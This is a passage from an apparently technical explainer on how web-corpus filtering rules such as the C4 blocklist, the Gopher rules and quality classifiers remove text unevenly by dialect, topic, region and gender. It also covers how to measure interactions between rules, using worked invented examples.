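Removing 42% of the 447,032 documents counted without the blocklist would leave about 259,000, or 0.07% of C4, the share that Dodge and colleagues report. The newer count for the standard version is 280,604, which is closer to 0.08%. The two teams may therefore agree about the corpus without the blocklist but differ by roughly 21,000 documents in their counts for the standard version.

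The gap may exist because Deas and colleagues applied the blocklist themselves. They write that they used the list to identify texts that would be filtered from the corpus, which could mean that they ran it on the larger version instead of downloading the smaller one. If so, they may have matched words slightly differently or used a different edition of the list from the fixed one in the build script. A looser definition of the dialect is a less likely explanation. For part of their analysis, they also included documents with a probability above 0.3 even when another label scored higher, but they describe the main counts as using the most likely label, as the earlier study did.

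In the recount, the blocklist also changed which kinds of African American English remained. Without the blocklist, the most frequently detected feature of the dialect was leaving out the verb "to be", as in "he running", but this was far less common in the standard version.

Without the blocklist, nearly 15% of the documents labelled as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with about 12% in the standard version. Combined with the document counts, these percentages imply that the blocklist removed about half of the documents that overlapped with lyrics and about 35% of the rest. Lyrics therefore account for only about a fifth of the dialect's losses, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher because the researchers' collection of lyrics was incomplete.

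### When two rules flag the same document

Leave-one-out removal applies the "but for" test, which lawyers use to decide whether an act caused a harm. An act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Similarly, the blocklist caused a document's removal if the document would be in the corpus without the blocklist.

The test has a well-known problem with duplicated causes. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so the test implies that neither fire caused the loss. Similarly, if both the blocklist and the length rule flag a short page with a swear word, the test implies that neither rule caused the page's removal.

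Some legal theorists use a broader test, in which a cause is any necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes this test. In a pass-all filter, a single flag is enough to remove a document, so every rule that flags the document counts as a cause. Counting the removals a rule causes under this test therefore gives its standalone count.

The "but for" test can miss much of a group's losses. In the worked example, the leave-one-out counts cover about three quarters of all the removed documents but only half of those in dialect A. The gap is even larger for dialect A's share. The full filter lowers that share by 2.31 percentage points, but the leave-one-out effects of the three rules add up to a fall of only 0.93 points.

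For real rules, it is sometimes possible to estimate how much these tests would miss without running them. Three of FineWeb's quality rules removed 10.1%, 12.5% and 3.7% of tokens when Penedo and colleagues applied them separately, and about 22% when they applied them together. The separate figures add up to 26.3%, so about 4 points of that are double counting. Switching off each rule in turn, with the other two still on, would return a total of between 18% and 20% of tokens, depending on how often all three rules flag the same document. The tests would therefore miss only about 2 to 4 of the 22 points, because these rules overlap little.

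The overlap is much greater for the English, repetition and stop-word filters that Mohri and colleagues tested. Their separate removals add up to 176% of the pool's tokens, but together they can't remove more than 87%, because 13% survived a stricter filter. The removed tokens must therefore have at least two flags on average, and since there are only three filters, at most about half can have only one. In a pipeline of just these three filters, at least half of the removed text would stay out whichever one was switched off.

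If two rules flag exactly the same documents, both have a leave-one-out removal of zero. A developer might conclude that neither rule matters and delete both, which would return all the documents those rules had removed to the corpus.

Switching off two rules at once would reveal this. In the worked example, switching off the blocklist and the length rule together returns 25 documents in dialect A, although the separate tests return only 10 and 5. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of rules. C4 has about nine rules, depending on how they are counted, which makes 36 pairs and 512 possible on/off combinations. Raffel and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing model designs. They changed one thing at a time and acknowledged that this could miss "second-order effects", but judged it impractical to test every combination. For a pass-all filter, stored flag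 patterns remove the need to run each combination separately.

### Why C4 can't rank its own rules

C4's published versions allow a leave-one-out comparison only for the blocklist. The uncleaned version has 1.1 billion English documents, and the rules other than the blocklist cut this to 395 million. We can't tell from these totals how many of the roughly 700 million missing documents each rule removed, because there is no version with, say, only the sentence minimum switched off.

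Penedo and colleagues come closest to filling this gap. After running their own basic filters and deduplication on the crawl C4 was made from, they applied several of C4's rules other than the blocklist. The end-of-line punctuation rule alone removed around 30% of tokens, and the others together removed about 7%. They don't report how much all of these rules remove together. If the rules only removed whole documents, the total would be between 30% and 37%, so switching off the punctuation rule would bring back between 23% and 30% of tokens. But this rule deletes lines, which can leave a page too short to pass another rule, so switching it off might bring back more.

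This figure and the blocklist's 21% come from different pools, one that had already been through FineWeb's basic filters and one that had been through the rest of C4's rules, so comparing them doesn't show that the punctuation rule matters more. Neither figure measures differences by dialect. To find out whether the blocklist affects African American English more than C4's other rules do, someone would have to label the documents in the uncleaned version by dialect and run each rule on them.

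## How do removals differ by dialect, topic and region?

Labelling documents by group and running each rule on them produces a rule-by-group table, which gives the fraction of each group that each rule removes. Building one takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the raw pool and give each document a group label, such as its dialect, topic or country.
2. Run every rule on every document and store the flags.
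3. For each rule and group, divide the number of flagged documents by the size of the group. The result is the rule's standalone removal rate in that group.
4. Compare the rates between groups, both as a ratio and as a difference.

For the invented pool of 1,000 documents, the table looks like this:

| Rule | Dialect A | Others | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 25% | 2% | 12.5 | 23 |
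| Length | 20% | 14% | 1.4 | 6 |
| Stop words | 15% | 8% | 1.9 | 7 |
| All three | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 20 |

The ratio of removal rates can make a rule look more important than it is. A rule that removes 0.2% of one group and 0.02% of another has a ratio of 10 but barely changes the corpus. For strict filters, the ratio can understate the effect. If a quality classifier removes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is only 1.09. But the first group keeps 2% of its documents and the second keeps 10%, so the first shrinks to a fifth of its previous size relative to the second. For filters that remove most of the pool, it's better to compare the fractions that survive.

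### Topics

The AboutMe study by Lucy and colleagues used 10.3 million websites to test ten filters: the Gopher rules, five quality models and four language detectors. Because web pages rarely include information about who made them, the researchers took the group labels from each site's "about" page, then ran the filters on a different, randomly chosen page from the same site.

"AboutMe" labeled topics by sorting websites' about pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% of pages from legal sites.

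| Topic of site | Any Gopher rule | Length | Repetition | Stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| Online shops | 40% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
| Photography | 35% | 29% | 16% | 14% |
| Blogs | 19% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Law | 19% | 13% | 9% | 5% |

The rule with the largest gap between fashion and law depends on whether we compare their removal rates by ratio or by difference. The stop-word rule has the highest ratio, at 4.0, compared with 2.5 for the length rule. But the length rule has the largest difference, at 20 percentage points, compared with 15 for the stop-word rule.

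The researchers read some pages from heavily filtered topics and found many lists of product names and specifications. Much of the original content was probably pictures, which text extraction discards. The remaining text is short and repetitive, with few ordinary sentences, so it tends to fail all three kinds of rule.

The Gopher rules removed about 28% of the sampled pages. At that rate, fashion's share falls from 1.6% to about 1.2%, and law's rises from 1.4% to 1.6%.

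Quality classifiers can shift topics much further, depending on the cutoff. One classifier, trained to recognise pages that Reddit users had linked to, gave high scores to news sites. When the researchers kept only the best-scoring tenth of pages, the share of news and media rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. When they removed only the worst-scoring tenth, the largest drop was in real estate, from 1.9% to 1.7%.

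The topics a filter favours depend on more than its reference text. Two of the filters used Wikipedia as their reference. One was a classifier, and the other measured how predictable a page is to a model trained on Wikipedia. Their average scores for the 50 topics were weakly correlated (0.38). The predictability scores correlated much more strongly with those of an English detector (0.86).

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) studied two newer quality classifiers. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM classifier scores them for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The researchers sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, product pages and comment sections, and used each classifier to select the 29 billion highest-scoring tokens.

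The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both increased the shares of politics, health, science and history, and of formats such as academic writing and tutorials. FineWeb-Edu's changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM's increased the shares of more formats. DCLM's also kept far more entertainment, games, comment sections and creative writing. Since each classifier kept about one token in seven, a topic whose pages all survived would have about seven times its original share.

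### Regions

Lucy and colleagues also assigned each website to the country that its about page mentions most often, which worked for 63% of sites. The Gopher rules' removal rates varied much less by region than by topic. The rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia.

The gap was relatively larger for the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, removed Eastern Asian pages 2.4 times as often as Northern European ones. All these pages had already passed a different English detector, so the gap isn't simply due to pages in Chinese or Japanese. Some pages were bilingual, and some were in English but full of names that can cause detection errors. Regions with lower English scores tended to have more non-English paragraphs.

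The ratio of 2.4 applies to a much stricter cutoff than developers normally use. The researchers removed pages that scored below 0.99, while the developers of the Pile, an earlier training corpus, used CLD2 with a cutoff of 0.5. Even the strict cutoff removed only 5.2% of all pages. Northern Europe's rate was presumably no higher, which would make the gap at most about seven percentage points.

Part of the gap comes from what the sites are about. Of the Eastern Asian sites, 29% belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment, which contained only 2.4% of all sites. CLD2 removed 13% of the pages in this cluster and about 5% of the rest. If it had removed Eastern Asian pages at those two rates, it would have removed about 7.3% of them, or 1.4 times the overall rate, so this cluster probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Even 1.4 may be too high, because Eastern Asian sites made up more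 than a quarter of the cluster and would have raised its removal rate.

To separate the effects of topic and region more systematically, the researchers ran a regression for each of the nine filters that produce a score. Each regression estimates how the score varies with topic, continent, page length, whether the site belongs to an individual or an organisation, and whether it comes from a core English-speaking country (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia or New Zealand). Each coefficient is the effect of one variable when the others stay the same.

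The table below gives results for five filters, in standard deviations of each filter's score. The second and third columns are differences between the published coefficients.

| Filter | Asia minus Europe | Highest minus lowest topic | Core English-speaking country | Doubling the length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 (language) | −0.11 | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.9% |
| CLD3 (language) | −0.17 | 0.26 | +0.07 | +0.13 | 6.1% |
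| fastText (language) | −0.15 | 0.68 | +0.11 | +0.21 | 17.5% |
| Reddit-link classifier (quality) | −0.09 | 1.16 | −0.07 | +0.08 | 7.7% |
| Wikipedia, web and books classifier (quality) | −0.08 | 0.98 | −0.15 | +0.14 | 12.4% |

Asian pages score lower on all three language detectors after controlling for topic and length. For the two quality classifiers, topic matters far more than region. The last classifier would score a Japanese page slightly higher than an otherwise similar British one, because its penalty for core English-speaking countries outweighs Europe's advantage over Asia.

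The regression provides little information about whose pages fall below CLD2's cutoff, because CLD2 gives most pages nearly the same score and the variables together explain less than 1% of the variance. A regression that predicted whether the filter removes a page, instead of the page's score, would show this more directly.

### Dialects

Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters disfavoured African American English, based on average scores rather than removal rates. They collected RedPajama-V2 texts to which the dialect classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8 for this dialect, and an equal number for White Mainstream English, then ran every filter on both sets. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

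A group with a lower average score usually loses more documents, but not always. If a filter keeps only the best-scoring tenth of documents, a group's removals depend on how many of its documents score that highly. A group with a low average but widely spread scores could keep a larger share of its documents than one with a higher average.

The African American English texts were also shorter, averaging 510 words or tokens (the paper doesn't specify which), compared with 785 for the others. In the AboutMe regressions, a difference of that size would lower the fastText score by about 0.13 standard deviations and the last classifier's score by about 0.09. Length may therefore explain some of the dialect gap.

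A second test compared three sources of African American English: transcripts of recorded conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the other two sources, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Longer texts usually score higher, and the lyrics were on average more than 20 times as long as the tweets, so length is unlikely to explain the second result. Such transcripts are rare online, so keeping more of them does little to preserve the dialect in a web corpus.

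Finished corpora suggest that quality classifiers can greatly reduce the dialect's share. It makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that the educational classifier selected. By the share formula, documents with this label survived at about one thirtieth of the average rate. However, many of them may be lyrics or forum posts, which an educational classifier would tend to reject in any dialect. The share is about 0.01% in DCLM, whose classifier keeps more creative writing and comments, but DCLM also started from a different raw pool.

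*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) studies how common American English is in several kinds of training data. It can reveal only a limited amount about filtering, because a dialect's share of the data doesn't by itself identify the rule responsible.

### Filters for harmful text

Documents can also be grouped by the people they mention. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) searched five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl for people's names. They matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then tested five filters for harmful text and two quality classifiers.

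The table shows the percentage of mentions removed. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective toxicity model | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
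| fastText toxicity model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Both quality classifiers did the opposite, and they changed the mix more because they removed much more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. The OpenWebText classifier would raise this share to 24.7%. The blocklist would lower it only to 21.2%, even though its removal rates for women and men differ by a larger ratio.

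The blocklist's removal rates are low partly because the researchers removed only the sentence containing a listed word. C4 discards the whole document, so it would also lose mentions elsewhere on the page.

Topic explains at least some of the gap between men and women. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it wasn't among the top five for Western women in the full samples. The word lists also match harmless text. The Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "married to", and the blocklist's included "dick", which is also a man's name.

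The quality classifiers did little to remove harmful text. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of the text overall and about 90% of what the harm filters flagged.

### When the labels are wrong

The removal rates for African American English cover documents that a classifier labeled as African American English, many of which may not be in the dialect. Native speakers who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues found features of the dialect less often in texts where the classifier was more confident.

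| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Confirmed by readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Many of the unconfirmed documents were lists of search terms and artists' names. The classifier learned from tweets, so it may treat such names as signs of the dialect. Raising the probability threshold, the usual way to get cleaner labels, would make these labels worse. This is also a problem for the comparison of 16 filters, which used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8. Those texts came from a different corpus, but if their labels had similar errors, some filters may have given low scores to lists of keywords rather than to the dialect.

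These five bands contain only about 60,000 documents, but 280,604 documents in the standard C4 have the label. Most of the labelled documents must therefore have had a probability below 0.5, which is possible because the label goes to the most likely of four categories. The readers didn't check any documents below 0.5.

The effect of label error on a removal rate depends on what happens to the mislabelled documents:

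rate for labelled documents = p × rate for genuine ones + (1 − p) × rate for mislabelled ones

As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose that p, the fraction of labels that are correct, is 44.7% and that the blocklist removes 42% of labelled documents, the figure from the original C4 study. If it removes mislabelled documents at 6.2%, the rate for White-aligned English, then it removes about 86% of the genuine ones. If it removes 70% of the mislabelled documents, perhaps because many are pornographic search terms, then it removes only about 7% of the genuine ones. The 42% figure is therefore consistent with the blocklist removing most of the genuine documents in the dialect or very few of them.

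To narrow this range, readers can check removed and kept documents separately. Suppose they confirm the dialect in 50% of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones. The true removal rate is then (0.42 × 0.50) ÷ (0.42 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.40), or about 48%. Deas and colleagues sampled both kinds, and their readers found the dialect more often in the texts the blocklist removed. This suggests the true removal rate is higher than the rate for labelled documents, although only about a quarter of the sample came from the removed texts.

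Topic and region labels seem more reliable, but their accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Wettig and colleagues report that their classifier agrees with a large language model on 93.5% of topic labels and 91.8% of format labels. These figures cover only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excludes 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. Agreement was 80.5% in the worst format category.

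The AboutMe study reports 91% accuracy for its country labels, counting a label as correct if the page mentioned the country. In a hand-checked sample of 200 pages, though, about 79% of the sites with a country label originated or operated in the country they mentioned most. Assigning sites to the wrong country usually makes regions look more alike than they are, because each region's figures include some sites from elsewhere.

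### How large a sample is needed?

Even with perfect labels, a removal rate estimated from few documents is imprecise. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies between random samples, is √(r(1 − r)/n) for a removal rate r and n documents. For example, a dialect that makes up 0.1% of a million-document sample has 1,000 documents, so a removal rate of 42% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

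That is precise enough to distinguish 42% from 6%, but not to split the dialect further. If its 1,000 documents were spread evenly over 50 topics, each topic would have 20, and the standard error within a topic would be about 11 points. Rare removals are also hard to measure, because a rule that removes 1% of the dialect would flag about ten documents, and another sample could easily contain five or fifteen.

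The harm-filter table shows that Perspective removed 0.13% of mentions of Western women and 0.11% of mentions of Western men. For the women, the difference is about five mentions per sample, which could easily be chance.

The formula also assumes that documents are independent. Pages from one website often share a footer, a topic and an author, so a thousand pages from 50 sites contain much less information than a thousand from different sites. AboutMe avoids this problem by taking one page per site. If a group is rare, a developer can run the group classifier on a much larger sample, then run the rules that need the most compute on every document in that group but only a fraction of the rest.

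### Separating dialect from topic and length

A group can lose more text than others for reasons unrelated to how its members write. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of English dialects, used text from the International Corpus of English. Cleaning kept 100% of the tokens from Great Britain, 41.5% from India and 38.0% from Canada. The paper attributes the variation to formatting, transcription quality and completeness, so it would be wrong to conclude that the cleaning rules disfavoured Canadian English.

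Standardisation is a way to adjust for such differences. It asks what a group's removal rate would be if the group had the same mix of topics, or of some other characteristic, as the comparison group. Suppose that the invented pool divides into music and everything else:

| Topic | Dialect A: documents | Removed | Others: documents | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 60 | 30 (50%) | 180 | 72 (40%) |
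| Everything else | 40 | 10 (25%) | 720 | 108 (15%) |
| Total | 100 | 40 (40%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |

Music makes up 60% of dialect A's documents but 20% of documents in other dialects, and the filter removes a lot of music in both groups. In dialect A, it removes 50% of music documents and 25% of the rest. If dialect A had the same mix of topics as the other dialects, its removal rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%, and the gap in removal rates would be 10 points instead of 20.

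The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a general version of this calculation in 1955. Her decomposition divides the gap between two rates into two parts that add up exactly:

- **Mix:** for each topic, multiply the difference in the topic's share between the groups by the average of their removal rates, then add up the results. Here this is 0.4 × 45% − 0.4 × 20% = 10 points.
- **Rates:** for each topic, multiply the difference in removal rates by the average of the topic's two shares, then add up the results. Here this is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 points.

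Half of the gap therefore comes from dialect A having more documents about music, and half from the filter removing more of dialect A within each topic. The averages treat the two groups symmetrically. When the gap in removal rates varies by topic, the answer can depend on which group's mix is used, but here the gap is 10 points in both topics.

The second part isn't necessarily an effect of dialect. Documents labeled "music" might be lyrics in one group and concert reviews in the other, so a finer set of topics could shrink the remaining gap. But finer topics leave fewer documents in each cell, so sampling error limits how finely topics can be divided. The loss in the first part can still do harm, since those documents are still missing from dialect A.

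A developer can prevent the shift in topics instead of adjusting for it afterwards. Wettig and colleagues tested quality filtering that first fixes how many tokens to take from each topic and format, then selects the best-scoring documents within each. The classifier then can't change the mix of topics, though it could still remove more of one dialect than another within a topic.

Standardising removal rates by the characteristic that a rule tests would hide the rule's effect. A length rule removes every document below its limit, whatever the dialect, so among documents of the same length the removal rate is the same for every group and the adjusted gap is always zero. The rule still removes a larger share of dialect A's documents if they are shorter. Adjusting for length makes sense for a language detector or a toxicity model, whose scores it may distort, but not for the length rule itself.

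## Why can auditing rules one at a time mislead?

Rule-by-group tables and leave-one-out tests both examine one rule at a time, so they can mislead when the rules' effects don't add up, which is often the case. The resulting error can be larger for one group than for another. A rule can even shrink a group's share when it runs alone but increase it in the full pipeline.

### Measuring an interaction

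To measure how two rules interact, compare what they remove together with what they remove separately. If v is the number of documents that a rule or set of rules removes from the raw pool, the interaction between rules i and j is:

interaction = v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j)

The interaction is zero if the separate removals add up to the joint one. It is negative if the rules overlap and positive if they are complementary. In the invented pool of 1,000 documents, all three pairs overlap:

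| Pair | Sum of separate removals | Removed together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist and length | 189 | 179 | −10 |
| Blocklist and stop words | 130 | 125 | −5 |
| Length and stop words | 233 | 192 | −41 |

In a pass-all filter whose rules don't edit text, the interaction between two rules is minus the number of documents that both flag, so it can't be positive. Adding the three interactions to the standalone total of 276 gives 220, the number of documents the filter removed. The sum is exact because no document in the pool has all three flags. Such a document would count three times in the total and then be subtracted three times, so one would have to add it back.

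Two rules can overlap even if they are unrelated. If one rule flags 20% of documents and an unrelated rule flags 10%, about 2% of documents will have both flags by chance. For unrelated rules, the expected fraction of documents that survive is the product of the fractions each rule keeps. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, so together the rules should remove 28%, not 30%. If they remove less than 28%, they tend to flag the same documents.

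### How much do real rules overlap?

Three of the studies described earlier give enough figures to compare separate and joint removals:

| Rules | Unit | Sum of separate removals | Prediction for unrelated rules | Removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gopher rules (Lucy and colleagues) | pages | 49.0% | 41.1% | 27.7% |
| Three rules added to FineWeb (Penedo and colleagues) | tokens | 26.3% | 24.3% | about 22% |
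| English, repetition and stop-word filters (Mohri and colleagues) | tokens | 176.1% | 93.6% | at most 87% |

(The 27.7% is an average of the rates for organisations and individuals, weighted by the number of websites. The 87% is an upper limit because it also includes removals by several other filters.)

In all three cases, the rules together remove less than predicted for unrelated rules. A rule may remove little that the others would keep. Among the Gopher rules, the length rule alone removes 20.1% of pages. The other seven rules or groups of rules have individual removal rates that add up to 28.8%, but together they remove only another 7.5% of pages.

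The amount of overlap also varies by topic. On fashion sites, the separate removal rates of the length, repetition and stop-word rules add up to 78%, while all the Gopher rules together removed 47% of pages. On legal sites, the figures are 27% and 19%. Adding up the separate rates would therefore give a gap between fashion and law of 51 percentage points instead of the actual 28.

For the filters that Mohri and colleagues tested, the published figures limit how much each one could matter in a pipeline of just those three. The English filter alone removes 71.8% of tokens, so the other two can add at most 15.2 points before reaching the 87% limit. The same reasoning gives a limit for each filter:

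| Filter | Removes alone | Returns if switched off, at most |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 32.3% |
| Repetition | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| Stop words | 49.6% | 15.2% |

Dropping the repetition filter would recover at most 16% of the pool, because other rules would still remove at least 39 of the 55 percentage points that it removes when tested by itself. A developer who had run only that test might expect to recover all 55.

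FineWeb's rules overlap much less, partly because they ran after language filtering, the Gopher rules and deduplication had already removed many of the pages that several rules would flag. Each rule also removes relatively little text. Two rules can't overlap on more text than the smaller one removes, so little text can be counted twice. Penedo and colleagues also tested a set of rules from C4. The two largest removed 2.8% and 4.3% of tokens, and the other three removed less than 0.5% each. Together they removed about 7%, close to the sum of what each removed separately.

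### Removals that need two rules

The last two stages of the FLUX pipeline show large complementarity. Line cleaning deletes boilerplate such as cookie notices, navigation links, lines mostly in capitals and one-word lines. The word-removal filter then rejects pages that lost more than 5% of their words.

Gowtham and colleagues report that the word-removal filter rejected 6,500,968 documents, about 15% of those that reached it. Line cleaning itself removed only the 1,163 documents that had no lines left. The word-removal filter would remove nothing without line cleaning, so the interaction between the two rules is +6,500,968 documents removed.

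The table shows how the three ways of counting divide these removals, taking the documents that survived the first 11 stages as the pool:

| Count | Line cleaning | Word-removal filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 1,163 | 0 | 1,163 |
| Leave-one-out | 6,502,131 | 6,500,968 | 13,003,099 |
| Sequential | 1,163 | 6,500,968 | 6,502,131 |

Switching off either stage restores the 6.5 million documents at that point in the pipeline, so the leave-one-out counts include them twice. When rules are complementary, standalone counts add up to too little and leave-one-out counts to too much, which is the reverse of what happens when rules overlap. If a pipeline has both kinds of interaction, the errors can partly cancel, so a sum close to the true total doesn't show that the individual counts are right.

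The two leave-one-out runs restore the same 6.5 million pages but not the same text. Leaving out the word-removal filter restores the pages in their cleaned form, which adds about 3.0 billion tokens. Leaving out line cleaning restores them whole, along with the lines deleted from pages that were kept anyway, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

An audit of line cleaning that looked only at which documents it removed would find almost nothing for any group. But if one group's pages often had short lines, as lyrics and product lists do, line cleaning would push more of that group's pages over the 5% limit. The log would list all of the resulting removals under the word-removal filter, which treats pages that lost the same amount of text alike, whatever their group.

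Testing complementary rules as a unit avoids counting their removals twice. Gowtham and colleagues did this in one experiment, adding line cleaning, the word-removal filter and a custom quality filter to an earlier version of the pipeline all at once. The yield after deduplication fell from 23.4 to 21.0 billion tokens, but this drop can't be divided among the three.

Their next experiment dropped C4's blocklist and added six line-cleaning rules, and the yield rose by 6.2 billion tokens to 27.2 billion. The added rules reduce the yield by deleting more lines and causing the word-removal filter to reject more pages, so dropping the blocklist almost certainly restored more than 6.2 billion tokens.

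Some developers write single rules whose conditions remove data only in combination. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection, describes rules for web pages about code that remove a page only if it fails a simple test and has a low quality score. These rules cut the web-code data from 0.958 to 0.458 trillion tokens. An auditor who tested either condition alone would find no removals, because neither is enough to remove a page.

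### How a rule's effect can change direction

Interactions can also change whether a rule raises or lowers a group's share. The next table gives dialect A's share of the invented pool for every combination of the blocklist (B), length rule (L) and stop-word rule (S).

| Rules on | None | B | L | S | B, L | B, S | L, S | B, L, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A documents | 100 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 65 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
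| All documents | 1,000 | 957 | 854 | 913 | 821 | 875 | 808 | 780 |
| Dialect A's share | 10.00% | 7.84% | 9.37% | 9.31% | 7.92% | 7.43% | 8.66% | 7.69% |

Applying the length rule alone lowers the dialect's share by 0.63 percentage points, from 10.00% to 9.37%. Applying it after the other two rules raises the share by 0.26 points, from 7.43% to 7.69%. The rule and the raw pool are the same in both cases.

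The direction depends on whether the length rule removes a larger fraction of the remaining dialect A documents than of the other remaining documents:

| Rules already on | L removes from dialect A | L removes from others | Change in dialect A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 100 (20.0%) | 126 of 900 (14.0%) | −0.63 points |
| B | 10 of 75 (13.3%) | 126 of 882 (14.3%) | +0.08 points |
| S | 15 of 85 (17.6%) | 90 of 828 (10.9%) | −0.65 points |
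| B and S | 5 of 65 (7.7%) | 90 of 810 (11.1%) | +0.26 points |

When the length rule runs last, the other two rules have already removed 15 of the 20 dialect A documents it flags, but only 36 of the 126 it flags from other dialects. It then removes 5 dialect A documents and 90 others, which raises dialect A's share.

A developer who wanted to restore the dialect's share might loosen the length rule based on the standalone figures. In the full pipeline, loosening it would mostly let in documents from the other dialects and lower the share further.

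The blocklist causes the change of direction. It overlaps with the length rule on only 10 documents, but all 10 are in dialect A, and the makeup of an overlap can affect a group's share more than its size does. The stop-word and length rules have the largest overlap of any pair, at 41 documents, but only 5 of these (12%) are in dialect A, close to the dialect's 10% share of the pool. With only the stop-word rule on, the length rule therefore lowers the share by about as much as it does alone.

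Two rules can each pass an audit alone and still shrink a group's share of the corpus when combined. In a second invented example, a pool has 100 documents in a dialect and 900 others, and each rule removes 20% of both groups. Either rule alone leaves the dialect's share at 10%. But the rules flag the same 180 documents among the others, perhaps because both catch the same spam, and different documents in the dialect. Together they remove 40 dialect documents and 180 others, so the dialect's share falls to 60/780, or 7.69%.

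Standalone tests would attribute none of this fall to either rule, while leave-one-out tests would attribute all of it to each, since switching off either rule brings the share back to 10%. The rules overlap by document count but are complementary in their effect on the share.

If filters don't edit text, their separate removal rates for a group of pages give only a range for their combined rate, which is at least the largest separate rate and at most the sum of the rates. Lucy and colleagues found that the Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites. An English filter set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 21% of the fashion pages, and a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, with a similar cutoff, removed 17%. A pipeline with all three could therefore remove anywhere from 47% to 85% of fashion pages. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that they studied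 filters "in isolation" while real pipelines layer and combine them, and they encourage work on the layered effects.

Developers can account for interactions between rules by testing each new rule on the documents left by the rules already chosen. Reflection's developers did this when they built Beam's web filters. At each step they scored many candidate rules on a sample of the remaining documents, dividing the rise in average quality by the fraction of tokens removed. They then looked at what the leading candidates would remove, picked one, applied it and repeated the search.

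This keeps a developer from adding a rule that duplicates earlier ones. However, each score applies only to the rules active at that step. A rule chosen early may become nearly redundant after later additions, and the procedure, as the report describes it, does not retest it. A rule's measured effect on a group also depends on when the rule is chosen. In the invented pool, the length rule would appear to harm dialect A if chosen first and to help it if chosen last.

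Reflection also reports a much larger effect of adding rules last than any in the invented pool. Its developers calculated that the usual Gopher-style filters would remove 80% to 88% of the tokens in each domain of their finished web data on science, code and mathematics. The developers' own filters had already selected this data, so these rates don't show how the Gopher-style filters would have treated the unfiltered technical pages.

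### Do low correlations rule out these problems?

At least some filters appear to overlap very little. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) calculate how strongly the filters for a three-trillion-token English corpus are correlated. They compared the Gopher rules, deduplication, a toxicity filter, a filter for personal information and a filter for text from test sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that two filters flag exactly the same documents, and 0 would mean that they agree only as often as chance predicts.

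The correlations were generally low, and Soldaini and colleagues concluded that the filters "are not redundant". The Gopher rules and deduplication were negatively correlated, especially among documents least like Wikipedia. They attribute this to random strings of characters, which the Gopher rules remove but which rarely have duplicates.

Because the filters overlapped little, together they removed more text than the developers had expected. The developers needed a corpus of a certain size, so they set the toxicity filters to remove about 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, although stricter settings that removed 29% to 35% had generally produced better models in their tests.

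These results are good evidence that each of the larger filters removes text that the others would miss, so dropping one would bring back much of what it had removed. They are weaker evidence that one can audit individual rules separately, partly because the comparison left out some kinds of overlap. It treated the Gopher rules as a single filter, so it couldn't detect overlap among the length, repetition and stop-word rules. It also used documents that had already passed the language filter, which had removed 61.7% of the data, so it couldn't detect overlap between that filter and the rest. That probably makes up a large part of the overlap in Mohri and colleagues' figures.

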